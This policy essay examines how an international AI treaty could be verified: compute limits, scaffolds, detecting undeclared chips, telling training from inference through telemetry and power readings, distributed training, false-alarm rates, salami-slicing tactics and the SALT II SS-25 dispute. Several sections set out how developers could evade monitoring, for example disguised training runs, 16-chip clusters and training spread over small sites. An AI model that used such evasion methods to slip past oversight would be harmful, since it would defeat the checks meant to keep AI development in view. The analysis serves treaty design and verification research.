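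If states signed a treaty today, the models that helped Anthropic's researchers would be permitted. If AI help doubled the pace of research, the compute needed for a given capability would fall ninefold a year instead of the threefold MIRI assumed. After two years, a training run of 10^24 FLOP could achieve what once took about 8 × 10^25 FLOP. This is only an illustration, since METR measured improvement on tasks and not training efficiency. A ban would also presumably slow the research. But the example shows why a treaty that limits training also has to account for how permitted models are used.

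### Banning scaffolds by type

A treaty rule that listed forbidden designs, such as agents that run for more than a day or split work among more than ten copies, would be a poor one. A shop using an agent to fix its delivery dates would need a licence if the agent used eleven copies. Anyone can write a basic scaffold in an afternoon, and the same design can improve one model's performance and worsen another's, as Liu and Han found with OpenCode. They also cite a finding that popular scaffolds come out in more than two new versions a day, which would overwhelm any licensing office.

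Governments have controlled software before. The United States treated cryptography as a military item until 1996, and in 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate export controls, added "intrusion software" to its list. Those programs have a fairly definite purpose, but the same agent loop can fix a website or design an AI experiment.

A ban on publication would be even harder to defend. American law treats nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment someone creates it, even outside government. Scher and colleagues note that it is unsettled whether the Constitution allows this. The Supreme Court might have settled the question in 1979, when the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case. Scaffold code is also ordinary software that many programmers share every day, while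 nuclear design interests few people.

### Retesting old models

Inspectors could retest permitted models as better scaffolds appear, without restricting the scaffolds themselves. MIRI's notes on Article XIII say that a new prompting method might make an old model perform much better. But the article only provides for tests of models trained under the treaty, which excludes all models trained before it took effect. The tests are also meant to inform decisions about whether to change the treaty's limits, and the article gives inspectors no power to restrict the models they test.

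A single test can miss abilities that a model gains from tools. In Caparelli Piochi's example, a model tested by itself scores below the danger threshold for hacking, but crosses it when it can run code and look up newly published security flaws. Retesting should therefore use several scaffolds, generous inference budgets and repeated runs. In *ReCreate* (2026), five scaffolds running GPT-4o solved 184 software problems between them, while the best one solved 147. Some of the difference must come from having five attempts, but an inspector who used only one scaffold would still have missed some problems the model could solve.

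Small tests are also unreliable. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 problems would detect a 13-point difference between scaffolds only about half the time, while one with 445 would detect a 5-point difference four times in five. Web access can also let agents look up the answers. In early runs, the DeepSeek and Alibaba models downloaded the published fix in 71% of attempts, so Liu and Han cut the agents off from the internet. An inspector who does the same prevents this copying but tests the agents without a tool that real users have.

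Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. To allow for later improvements, Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, which applies restrictions before a model reaches the dangerous level. A buffer is sensible for hosted models, but it would restrict some that never become dangerous.

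Negotiators should extend Article XIII to every model that runs in a declared facility, and let the technical body limit how companies serve a model that fails a test. If the model's parameters are public, governments can use a failed test only as a warning about what people can already do with the model.

### Prohibiting uses

The third option is to ban using a model to improve general-purpose AI, whatever the scaffold. The nine-month wait that Lifland and colleagues propose is a milder version, since it restricts only recent models. A ban on use would not affect the shop or stop programmers from publishing scaffolds. It would cover the five programmers if they used their agents to develop better training methods, but not if they used them to look for a new drug.

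To tell these uses apart, someone has to read customers' work. If a company handles a billion requests a day and its classifier wrongly flags one in a thousand, reviewers would face a million false alarms daily. Scher warns that governments could misuse such monitoring for surveillance and political repression, or suppress legitimate research.

A rule could reduce the intrusion by applying only to large, sustained projects, which most customers would never run. The reporting threshold of 10^24 FLOP a month suggested for heavy inference is too high for this purpose. Four hundred copies of a model the size of R1, each writing 50 tokens a second continuously, would use about 4 × 10^21 FLOP a month, not counting the text they read. A better trigger would combine the number of copies working together with how long they run, for example a hundred copies for a week. The host would ask what such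 a project was for and scan its work for AI research, and a person would review the work only if the scan found something.

For models that companies host, this is the best of the three rules when combined with retesting to show which models need it. It is much weaker for models with public weights. At a tenth of full speed, 16 H100s could run about 430 copies of R1 at 50 tokens a second each. The five programmers could therefore buy these chips for about $500,000, stay within MIRI's limit for unmonitored hardware and run their whole project with no host to question them.

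## What inspectors can detect, from large pretraining runs to small fine-tuning runs

Inspectors would have very little to look for if five programmers used 16 chips of their own. They would have much more to look for if a company were pretraining a frontier model, which takes a building full of chips, enough power to run them and people to keep the site running. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites Meta's experience training Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s. In one 54-day period, Meta recorded 419 hardware failures, or about eight a day.

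The table compares five activities. The power figures assume about 1 kilowatt per chip, including cooling, the ratio Koopmanschap and Barten use. The entries in the last column are judgements.

| Activity | Example | Chip-hours | Power | Network traffic | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large pretraining | Llama 3.1-405B: 16,384 chips for at least 54 days | Over 21 million | 16 megawatts | Heavy and constant between chips | Researchers, technicians, builders, suppliers |
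| Reinforcement learning | R1-Zero: equal to 512 chips for eight days | 101,000 | 0.5 megawatts | Heavy in bursts, light while the model writes | A research team |
| Fine-tuning | V3's chat version: equal to 512 chips for ten hours | 5,000 | 0.5 megawatts | Heavy between chips, but brief | A few engineers |
| Distillation | *s1*: 16 chips for 26 minutes | 7 | 16 kilowatts | Requests to the teacher's host, then as for fine-tuning | A few engineers and the host's staff |
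| Scaffold building | The five programmers with a rented model | None of their own | An office | Requests to the model's host | A few programmers and the host's staff |

Llama's pretraining took about 200 times as many chip-hours as R1-Zero and three million times as many as *s1*. Inspectors will not detect a 26-minute run from its electricity use. They have a better chance of detecting the smaller activities before the run, through a chip purchase or a large order of model output, or afterwards, when someone uses the finished model.

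### Finding chips that nobody has declared

Inspectors can recognise large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts and fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. Removing that much heat takes cooling towers or a large chiller plant, which would be unusual for such a small building. A data centre with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container, with nothing distinctive visible from outside. A program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all the smaller ones, but the sample included only four of those.

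Electricity records have a similar limit. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, refrigerated warehouses and cryptocurrency mines. A customer using 100 kilowatts is hard to pick out because millions of others use a similar amount.

Sales records can help inspectors find smaller clusters. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Most of those presumably belong to ordinary businesses, but a million chips could form more than 60,000 clusters of 16 chips each.

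All of this assumes the owner isn't trying to hide. If a state is, Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out a secret site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, although the larger one would be hard to conceal. Their lower limit for satellite detection comes from a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better.

### What 16 chips can do

MIRI's draft counts chips together if they are in the same place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together over a network. The set is a covered chip cluster only if it exceeds 16 H100-equivalents, so a set of exactly 16 is legal without a declaration.

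Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic and reach half their peak speed. An H100 does about 1.98 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, so

16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s

At that rate the cluster reaches the 10^23 limit on post-training in 73 days. Scher and colleagues say their cluster limit makes it "somewhat impractical" to reach the prohibited level on undeclared chips. That description fits the two years needed to reach 10^24, but not a 73-day post-training run.

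The draft allows for lowering the limit, perhaps to 8 H100-equivalents. That would help less than one might hope.

| Undeclared H100s allowed | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 8 | 15 days | 5 months | 4 years |
| 4 | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| 1 | 4 months | 3.2 years | 32 years |

Negotiators would have to require monitoring of any group of two H100s to protect the post-training limit as strongly as the draft protects the limit on new models. Standard research workstations have four to eight chips, though often slower ones, so inspectors would have to visit many university departments.

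The 73-day figure is a best case for the violator. It applies to fine-tuning or continued pretraining, which can keep chips busy. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning ran at under 5% of peak speed, and at that rate 16 chips would need about four and a half years to reach 10^23 FLOP. But the same chips could repeat R1-Zero's whole run in nine months and stay far below the limit. A smaller model would also use the chips more efficiently.

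So the 10^23 FLOP limit is a legal rule that nothing physically enforces on undeclared chips. The start-up could finish its 8 × 10^22 FLOP in about 58 days on 16 H100s, and the university group could train its student model in under a week. Inspectors would learn of either project only if somebody told them or they already had a reason to visit.

The draft could make more use of sales records. It asks states for "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, but Scher and colleagues chose not to require a register of these loose chips because they expect few to be unaccounted for once states have catalogued the larger clusters. That may be right for a ban at 10^24, but a register of owners is worth having for a limit that 16 chips can exceed in ten weeks, and it would be much less intrusive than monitoring what the chips do.

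### Six layers of verification

Inspectors can learn far more about chips in a declared data centre. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of verification, drawing partly on interviews with 18 experts. Three use equipment:

- Security features built into the chips keep records of what the chips have done. These could give the most precise evidence, but a government has to trust chips that its rival may have designed, and owners might have to replace older ones.
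- Network taps copy the data that passes between chips, so that inspectors can compare it with the work the operator declared. Engineers could add some versions to existing hardware.
- Sensors outside the chips measure things like power. Inspectors use the readings to estimate how much computation took place, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the operator described it correctly.

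The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. Governments could start these quickly because they already use them for other purposes. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal those people are and how well they lie.

Suppose a company declares a site with 2,000 H100s, which can supply 1.44 million chip-hours in a month. The company lists jobs totalling 1.3 million chip-hours and says the chips were otherwise idle, but inspectors find from power readings that the chips were busy for 1.4 million. The missing 100,000 chip-hours are only 7% of the total, but that is enough to repeat R1-Zero. Inspectors can find a pretraining run of 20 million chip-hours with rough accounts, but to find reinforcement learning they need accounts accurate to within a few per cent. That accuracy is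 hard to get from power readings, because the power a chip draws for a given amount of computation varies with the job.

If the totals match, the company may still have lied about what the jobs were. Inspectors can divide the declared work into short segments, choose some at random and repeat them on a small cluster that both sides trust. If a fraction f of the segments is false and inspectors rerun n of them, then

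chance of choosing at least one false segment = 1 − (1 − f)^n

With 300 reruns, inspectors have a 95% chance of catching a false report that covers 1% of the work, but only a 26% chance if it covers 0.1%. Reruns also need care because the same model can give slightly different results on different chips.

Baker and colleagues think that each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, and that together the layers would cover one another's weaknesses. They expect that a determined state could evade the equipment-based layers until researchers make substantial progress. They limited their study to projects that use thousands of chips for months, which includes large pretraining runs and the cloud company's 20,000 H100s, but not most of the fine-tuning and distillation that a treaty would also have to regulate.

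MIRI's draft calls for most of the same measures, along with resident inspectors and tamper-proof cameras. If the technical body still can't be sure what the chips are doing, the draft sensibly requires the operator to switch them off, and inspectors can confirm with confidence that they are off.

### Telling training from inference by network traffic

Inspectors at a declared site have to tell permitted inference from restricted training. One way is to look at how much the chips need to communicate.

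When a company trains a large model, it usually gives different chips different pieces of text. After each step, the chips have to combine the parameter changes each has calculated. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, these changes take up 200 gigabytes. Sending them over a single 400-gigabit-per-second link, a common speed in modern data centres, takes 4 seconds. At 25 gigabits per second it takes about a minute, and over a 100-megabit home connection it takes more than four hours. A copy of the model that just answers questions only needs to send out its answers, which are a few kilobytes each.

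Training needs faster connections between chips than running a model does, and inspectors can use this difference to prevent training as well as to detect it. Scher and colleagues point out that a site whose chips are connected by slow cables can run models but can't effectively train them with the algorithms of 2025. The limit on connection speed has to apply between servers, not within them, because a large model may need several closely linked chips just to answer a question.

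The limit only partly applies to reinforcement learning, because copies of the model hardly need to communicate while they generate their attempts. Training methods that require less frequent communication also weaken the limit, and researchers are improving them.

### Telling training from inference by power and telemetry

Chips also behave differently when they train a model, calculating for a while and then pausing to exchange results or update the parameters. Three studies from 2026 tested whether a program could recognise these signs without seeing any code or data.

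Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a program to detect AI training from telemetry, the readings a chip reports about itself. They recorded nine readings once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. The runs covered training, inference and unrelated work such as graphics and cryptocurrency mining. The program classified 30-second stretches of the readings with 98.2% accuracy. It detected 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else.

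They also spent five rounds disguising training and improving the program in response. The program caught nearly all the disguised runs that used several chips. The hardest cases came from an evader who had studied an earlier version of the program. When that type of disguise was new to the program, it caught between 43% and 87% of these runs. It did worst when inference was mixed with light fine-tuning, which changes only a small share of the parameters.

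These results hold only if the readings are genuine. An operator who controls the software can falsify them, so a treaty would need chips that protect the readings from tampering. Rahman and Tajdari also used at most eight chips at a time, and they didn't test services with many simultaneous users, which are most of what a commercial data centre runs.

With an outside sensor, inspectors don't need to trust the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200, a newer version of the H100. From five-second recordings, their program distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including on AI models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power while the chip updated the parameters. Light fine-tuning mixed with inference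 was again the hardest to catch, at 48% to 88%, but adding a rule that looked for the dip raised this to at least 98%. Inspectors would need a probe on every chip they wanted to monitor, and probably people on site to guard the probes.

A single power meter for a whole building would be much cheaper. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for signs of training in a facility's total power use, which rises and falls about once a second during a training run. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise they found hid training from 73% of the five-minute checks, but combining a day of checks detected 87% of the runs disguised this way. In small experiments, the most effective disguises required 93% to 267% more computation to train an equally good model.

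| Study | What it measured | Where | Main result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own readings | Up to eight real chips | 98.2% accuracy | 43% to 87% caught |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in the power cables | One real chip | 97% accuracy | 48% to 88% caught, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of a whole facility | Simulation | At least 96% caught in five minutes | 27% caught in five minutes, 87% in a day |

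The building meter is the most practical design, but the evidence for it is the weakest because Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real facility. Their simulated data centre also gave one large job 90% of the AI workload's peak power. Eight small training and fine-tuning runs shared the rest, both with and without a violation, and the researchers set the alarm so that these runs wouldn't trigger it. A meter like this might reveal that a site has switched from inference to a large training run, but it wouldn't detect a fine-tuning run on 1% of the chips.

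### Why reinforcement learning blurs the difference

None of the three studies lists a reinforcement-learning run among its tests, which is a serious gap given how much R1 gained from one.

About three-quarters of R1-Zero's operations, or 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, were for training, and the rest were for generating attempted answers. If chips ran at the same speed as in V3's pretraining, training took only about 10,000 of the run's 101,000 chip-hours. The other nine-tenths went to generating answers, marking them and waiting. An inspection program that classified the run 30 seconds at a time could reasonably label most of it as inference.

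The timing also differs. With 512 chips, R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps would have come about 68 seconds apart on average, whereas the building meter is meant to detect a cycle of roughly one second. Each step may contain faster cycles, but nobody has shown that the meter would detect them. A company can also put the writing and the training on separate chips, so that most of the site is doing inference and only a small part is changing parameters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that the signs of training and inference will become harder to tell apart as the two kinds of work converge.

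Inspectors could get round the problem by checking whether the model has changed, instead of monitoring power use. An operator who claims to be running a permitted model can give inspectors a copy of its parameters at the start and a record of its prompts and answers afterwards. If inspectors rerun a sample of the prompts on the copy and the answers keep matching, the model hasn't changed. Reinforcement learning changes the model with every step, so the answers would soon stop matching. The test requires a trusted cluster that can run the model and a complete record from the operator. Power readings and network taps would help inspectors check that the record is complete.

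The cloud company would pass this check unless it later trained on the answers it kept. The five programmers' rented copies would also pass.

### Training spread over many small sites

Inspectors can check declared data centres more easily than chips at undeclared sites, so a violator might spread a run across many small sites. Rahman, who works at MIRI, built a simulator to study how large such a run could be, and concludes that this leaves a real gap in enforcement. He estimates that within about two years, a developer could exceed 10^24 FLOP with about $1.6 million of hardware, while keeping each site within the draft's chip limit. Exceeding the EU's threshold of 10^25 would cost about $31 million, and exceeding California's 10^26 about $3.8 billion.

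The low end of this range is the most believable. Developers have already used a method like this to train a 72-billion-parameter model with 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and 10^24 is only about twice that. At 10^26, Rahman is extrapolating about 200-fold, and his own figures suggest that the result would be no better than a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in a normal data centre. He also writes that spread-out training could pass every existing or proposed threshold, which is a little overstated, because his estimates stop at 10^26 and Aguirre and Miotti's group would set the limit at 10^27.

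Under MIRI's draft, chips that work together over a network count as one covered cluster, however slow the connection. A scheme like this would therefore be illegal from the start, but inspectors would have no obvious way to detect it. Rahman doubts that monitoring internet traffic would help, because the volumes are no greater than an ordinary household's and encryption hides the content. Capping everyone's internet speed would be an extreme burden on the public.

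Rahman recommends four measures instead: a chip register, rewards for whistleblowers, short-notice inspections, and a limit on memory as well as speed. The memory limit would be 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a set that stays within the draft's current limit on speed can hold a much larger model than 16 H100s can. Rahman estimates that the memory limit would raise the cost of an illegal 10^25 FLOP run by about half and require about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. The draft should adopt this limit, since it would affect few people who aren't already covered.

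More sites mean more purchases, more technicians and more people who might talk. At 10^26 FLOP a private group would need thousands of sites, and someone would very likely notice. At 10^24 FLOP it would need very few, so whistleblowers are least likely to report the cheapest violation. Rahman rates whistleblowing as highly effective against private groups but not against states, which can threaten their own citizens. A register with chips that report their location would work better against states, but existing chips can't do this.

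### How many alarms would be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose inspectors check 10,000 workloads in declared data centres. Ten are prohibited training runs. Another 1,000 are fine-tuning runs below 10^22 FLOP, which the draft allows without approval, and the remaining 8,990 are inference or ordinary computing. With Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, and one check per workload, the alarms would be:

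| Workload | Number | Share flagged as training | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited training | 10 | 98.9% | 10 |
| Lawful fine-tuning | 1,000 | 98.9% | 989 |
| Inference and other work | 8,990 | 3.06% | 275 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | | **1,274** |

More than 99% of the alarms would be false. Most would come from workloads that the program had correctly identified as training, because it can't determine how large a run is or whether anyone approved it. A better sensor wouldn't fix this. If operators had to declare their small fine-tuning runs, and inspectors could confirm the declarations, 285 alarms would remain, 275 of them false. Article IV of the draft exempts runs below 10^22 FLOP from oversight, but Article VII lets the technical body ask for a declaration of everything that the chips in a covered cluster do, and the body should use that power.

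Longer observation would help with the rest. Kimpson and colleagues combined a day of readings and had 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated cases. At that rate, the 8,990 innocent workloads would produce about 13 false alarms, few enough for inspectors to follow up by asking for code or rerunning the work.

The check may perform worse in real data centres. Some lawful jobs, such as processing a large batch of prompts overnight, have a rhythm like training and will set off the alarm every night. Inspectors would need a list of these jobs for each site and would have to check it regularly, in case an operator disguised prohibited work as a listed job. The ten violators may also be better than average at avoiding detection. If they used the disguise that Rahman and Tajdari found hardest to detect, the same check would catch about four of them, with as many false alarms as before.

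An alarm is therefore a reason to look more closely, and very weak evidence of a breach.

### What inspectors can establish

The table assumes that inspectors have the access MIRI's draft would give them at declared sites. The middle column covers equipment that researchers have proposed or tested on a small scale.

| Activity | Detectable now | Needs new hardware | Rests on human sources |
|---|---|---|---|
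| Large pretraining | Sites above about 10,000 H100s, unless a state hides them well; size and methods of declared runs | Proof that a declared site has no undeclared run | Well-hidden sites |
| Reinforcement learning | Size and methods of declared runs | Secure records and reruns to show that a model in use isn't changing | Runs on undeclared chips |
| Fine-tuning | Declared runs | Tamper-proof readings or probes to find undeclared runs at declared sites | Runs on 16 chips or fewer |
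| Distillation | Large purchases in the host's records; model-written text in declared training data | The same equipment as for fine-tuning | Purchases through middlemen; use of public models as teachers |
| Scaffold building | Heavy, sustained use of a hosted model | Little that would help | Nearly everything else, including work on privately owned chips |
| Training spread over small sites | Unusual chip purchases, if states keep a register | Chips that report their location | Who is running the sites, and why |

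## Small steps that add up to a violation

Salami slicing means reaching a forbidden end through steps that are each too small or too ambiguous to provoke a response. Inspectors may detect everything a developer does and still find no single act worth a confrontation between governments. The name dates from at least the late 1940s. According to *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021), the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have beaten his rivals by getting them to cut off parts of their own party one after another, like slices of salami.

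### Why a large threat fails

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling compares the tactic to what a child does when his parents tell him not to go in the water. He first sits on the bank with his feet in. When nobody objects, he stands up, which puts no more of him in the water than before. Then he wades about and goes a little deeper. Soon he is swimming, and his parents ask only that he stay where they can see him.

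The parents' threat covers going "in" the water, but no single movement clearly counts as going in. Schelling points out that nearly every commitment has a similar grey area. No country starts a war because a few drunken soldiers wander across its border. An opponent can therefore try a small trespass and, if anyone objects, call it an accident and withdraw without embarrassment. If nobody objects, the trespass sets a precedent for a larger one.

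*Credible Commitments*, a set of lecture notes by Slantchev, describes a hypothetical Soviet takeover of West Berlin in small steps. Border clashes give the Soviet Union a reason to send troops to keep things calm. The communist side then closes the road to the city as an exercise of sovereignty, and East Germany offers to take over supplying the city. Each move has an explanation, and the Western allies never face a clear moment to decide whether this is an invasion.

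### A simple model

Suppose a state responds only when the gain it suspects exceeds what a confrontation would cost it:

suspected gain = chance that the step is a deliberate breach × gain if it is

In this invented example, the forbidden system gives the defector a 100-point advantage, and the responder loses 20 points by confronting the defector. If the defector builds the system in one illegal run and the responder is 90% sure of what it has seen, the suspected gain is 90 points, so the responder acts. If the defector splits the work into five steps of 20 points, the suspected gain from each step is only 18 points, less than the 20 the responder would lose, so the responder never acts.

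Ambiguity lets the defector take bigger steps. When a good excuse lowers the responder's confidence to 30%, a step of 66 points is still just small enough to go unanswered, so the defector can complete the violation in two steps. A harsher threat can deter less, because carrying it out usually harms the responder more as well. If the responder's only option were an airstrike that would lose it 60 points, it would let a 66-point step pass even at 90% confidence.

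The responder does better if it remembers earlier steps. Say it starts out thinking there is a 10% chance of a secret programme, and each step is twice as likely if the programme exists as if it doesn't. Each step then doubles the odds. With four steps of 25 points, the results are:

| Step | Defector's gain so far | Suspected gain from this step alone | Chance of a programme, given all steps | Suspected gain from all steps |
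|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 4.5 | 18% | 4.5 |
| 2 | 50 | 4.5 | 31% | 15 |
| 3 | 75 | 4.5 | 47% | 35 |
| 4 | 100 | 4.5 | 64% | 64 |

A responder who looks only at the latest step never comes near 20. One who adds the steps together acts after the third, but by then the defector has 75 points and may be able to keep them. Schelling distinguishes deterrence, which stops an opponent from starting something, from compellence, which makes an opponent do something, such as retreat. Compellence is harder because the responder has to make the first move and set a deadline. If a confrontation can prevent only the last 25 points, its expected benefit at 47% confidence is about 12, so the responder should again do nothing. An AI developer could delete a model's parameters on demand, but nobody could be sure that it hadn't kept a copy.

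### Two years of permitted work

A company with 10,000 H100s starts from a public model trained, like V3, with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Over two years it takes four steps, all in declared data centres. The last column gives each step's compute-equivalent gain. Three of these figures are invented, and the 2.6 comes from Ord's rule of thumb for a company that uses four times as much inference on each task.

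| Months | Step | Under MIRI's draft | Innocent explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Three post-training runs of 8 × 10^22 FLOP | Legal with inspectors' consent | Customers want a better coding assistant | 5 times |
| 9–12 | Training on a sanctioned model's answers, with 9 × 10^21 FLOP | Legal without approval | Answers from a model cost less than answers from experts | 2 times |
| 13–18 | Growth from 10,000 to 40,000 H100s for inference | Legal if declared | Demand is rising | 2.6 times |
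| 19–24 | A scaffold that coordinates several hundred copies | Probably legal, unless it is for AI research | Every AI company improves its agents | 1.5 times |

The gains multiply to a factor of 39, so the old model would perform like one trained with about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, over a hundred times the Strict Threshold. This estimate is probably too high, because the gains overlap, and a scaffold adds less to a model that has already been post-trained. If overlap halves the gain in orders of magnitude, the total is about 6, and the result is equivalent to a training run of 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, which no developer could legally carry out.

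The four explanations also amount to one, that the business is growing. In the model above, innocent steps were independent, so each new one was fresh evidence. But a company with a popular product would take all four steps, so inspectors learn little from the fourth that they didn't know after the first. They should look instead for details that growth doesn't explain. If customer traffic has only doubled, the company needs 20,000 of its 40,000 chips to serve it. That leaves 20,000, as many as the cloud company used for its month of hard problems. If all three post-training runs rewarded the model for designing AI experiments, the coding-assistant explanation is weak too.

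There may also be no plan to discover. Competition alone could lead a company through the same four steps.

Proposals to deter AI projects by threat run into the same difficulty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that the United States and China each threaten to sabotage the other's most dangerous AI projects, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks has suggested, as one possible red line, thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, objects that the help AI gives to researchers grows smoothly, so a rival would find it hard to show that a developer had crossed the line. Post-training and scaffolds can also add abilities that even the developers didn't foresee, and a foreign government knows less than they do. The plan is also partly circular, because states are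 supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but they need inspections to know when to carry it out.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Foreign governments can see both more easily, and a line there would restrict the company's move from 10,000 chips to 40,000. It would restrict the other three steps less, because the company could take them with the chips it already had. Carlsmith worries about effort shifting in this way, because better algorithms let developers do more with any computing power that escapes the restrictions.

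### The 5% rule and the SS-25

Cold War negotiators tried to stop a similar build-up of small changes by setting a numerical limit. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (SALT II, 1979) allowed the United States and the Soviet Union one new type of light intercontinental missile each. Both could still modernise old types, so the treaty had to define when a modified missile became a new one. It counted a missile as new if it differed from those already tested by 1 May 1979 in its number of stages or type of fuel, or by more than 5% in length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight. Throw-weight is roughly the combined weight of the warheads, the equipment that aims and releases them, and any decoys.

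The fixed date was good drafting because the rule compared every version with the 1979 original. Otherwise, five successive changes of 5% could have compounded to 28%. The 5% limit was a compromise. The Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984) reports that the Carter administration first wanted to ban almost all modifications. But both countries' militaries had modernisation plans to protect, and changes smaller than 5% would have been hard to detect from a distance.

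In October 1982 the Soviet Union began testing a missile that Americans called the SS-24, and declared it as its one new type. In February 1983 it tested another, the SS-25, which carried a single warhead and could travel on a truck. Soviet officials described the SS-25 as a modernised SS-13, an unsuccessful missile from the 1960s. They had deployed only 60 SS-13s.

The Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986) reports that the American arms control agency put the SS-25's throw-weight at 50% above the SS-13's. The Federation of American Scientists' *RT-2PM* says the Americans claimed it was twice the SS-13's. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, replied that the Americans had underestimated the old missile and overestimated the new one. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords* reports an official Soviet statement in June 1985 that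 no second new type existed and that Washington had made the accusation to justify its own new missiles.

If the 50% figure is used, the Soviet defence holds only if the American estimates were far off. If the estimate for the SS-25 was right, the missile complied with the rule only if the SS-13's true throw-weight was at least 43% higher than the Americans estimated. Smaller errors on both missiles could have had the same effect. The United States couldn't rule out such errors, because it had never collected complete data on the SS-13. The Soviet Union didn't publish specifications, and it encoded much of the test data that its missiles sent back by radio. SALT II prohibited encoding only where it impeded verification, and American officials admitted that deciding when it did was a judgement call.

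As a backup, the treaty required the warhead on a single-warhead missile of an old type to make up at least half of the throw-weight, so that nobody could leave room to add more warheads later. The White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985) found that the SS-25 was an illegal new type, and added that even if it was an old type, it broke the half-weight rule. Moscow said it had flown a light instrument package in place of the real warhead. Overlapping rules like these make excuses harder, because an explanation that satisfies one rule may reveal a violation of another.

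In 1984, the Federation of American Scientists considered the charge unproven and saw no new threat in the missile. It also thought the Soviet Union had probably planned to use this loophole when the treaty was drafted, and that the United States could have closed it by naming the missiles eligible for modernisation.

Washington had few options between protesting and giving up the limits. In a statement of 27 May 1986 (Reagan Library, 1986), President Reagan complained that SS-25 deployment "continues apace" and abandoned the treaty's numerical limits. Days later his defence secretary counted 72 of the missiles in the field. Reagan's case rested on more than the SS-25, and he wrote in *National Security Decision Directive 260* (Office of the Historian) that four reports, taken together, showed a continuing pattern of Soviet breaches. The definition caused trouble again in a later negotiation,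 where the Soviet side refused to count throw-weight at all, as the negotiator Edward Rowny recalls in *Engineer Memoirs* (U.S. Army Corps of Engineers).

If a treaty lets developers modify old AI models, its parties could have the same quarrel over what the original was. They should deposit sealed copies of those models, with their test results, on the day the treaty takes effect. This would be easy for public models.

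### Why states breach treaties

In their 1993 article "On Compliance", Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argue that states generally intend to keep the treaties they sign. They attribute most breaches to unclear wording, governments that lack the staff or money to make their own citizens comply, and the time it takes to change. If they are right, it would be a mistake to assume that a breach is part of a plan. They consider sanctions costly and rarely helpful, so they want treaty bodies to concentrate on openness, clarification and technical assistance.

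In "Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?" (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that states comply so often because most treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. A treaty that requires a real sacrifice also creates a temptation to cheat, so it needs a punishment at least large enough to cancel the gain from cheating.

Arms control gives some support to both sides. *Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister, 2005) attributes most American complaints under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles to Soviet sloppiness and disagreements over procedure. For example, the Soviet Union moved missiles on their launchers nearly 200 times in ways the treaty didn't allow, but it had notified the Americans of these moves, and it changed the practice after discussions. The United States also spent years accusing the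 Soviet Union of probable nuclear tests above a 150-kiloton limit, then withdrew the charge in 1990 after taking measurements at the Soviet site and correcting for its geology. But the Soviet Union also failed to declare 72 missiles of a banned type that it had transferred to three East European allies, and the United States concluded that the Soviets had negotiated in bad faith.

Under an AI treaty, many early breaches would probably fit the Chayes account. Companies would take most of the steps, and their governments might learn of them months later. A ministry could honestly count three training runs separately when foreign inspectors thought it should combine them. Many ministries would have nobody able to check a FLOP estimate. Yet the treaty would require about as large a sacrifice as any treaty requires, since each great power would give up a technology it fears the other could use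 to dominate it.

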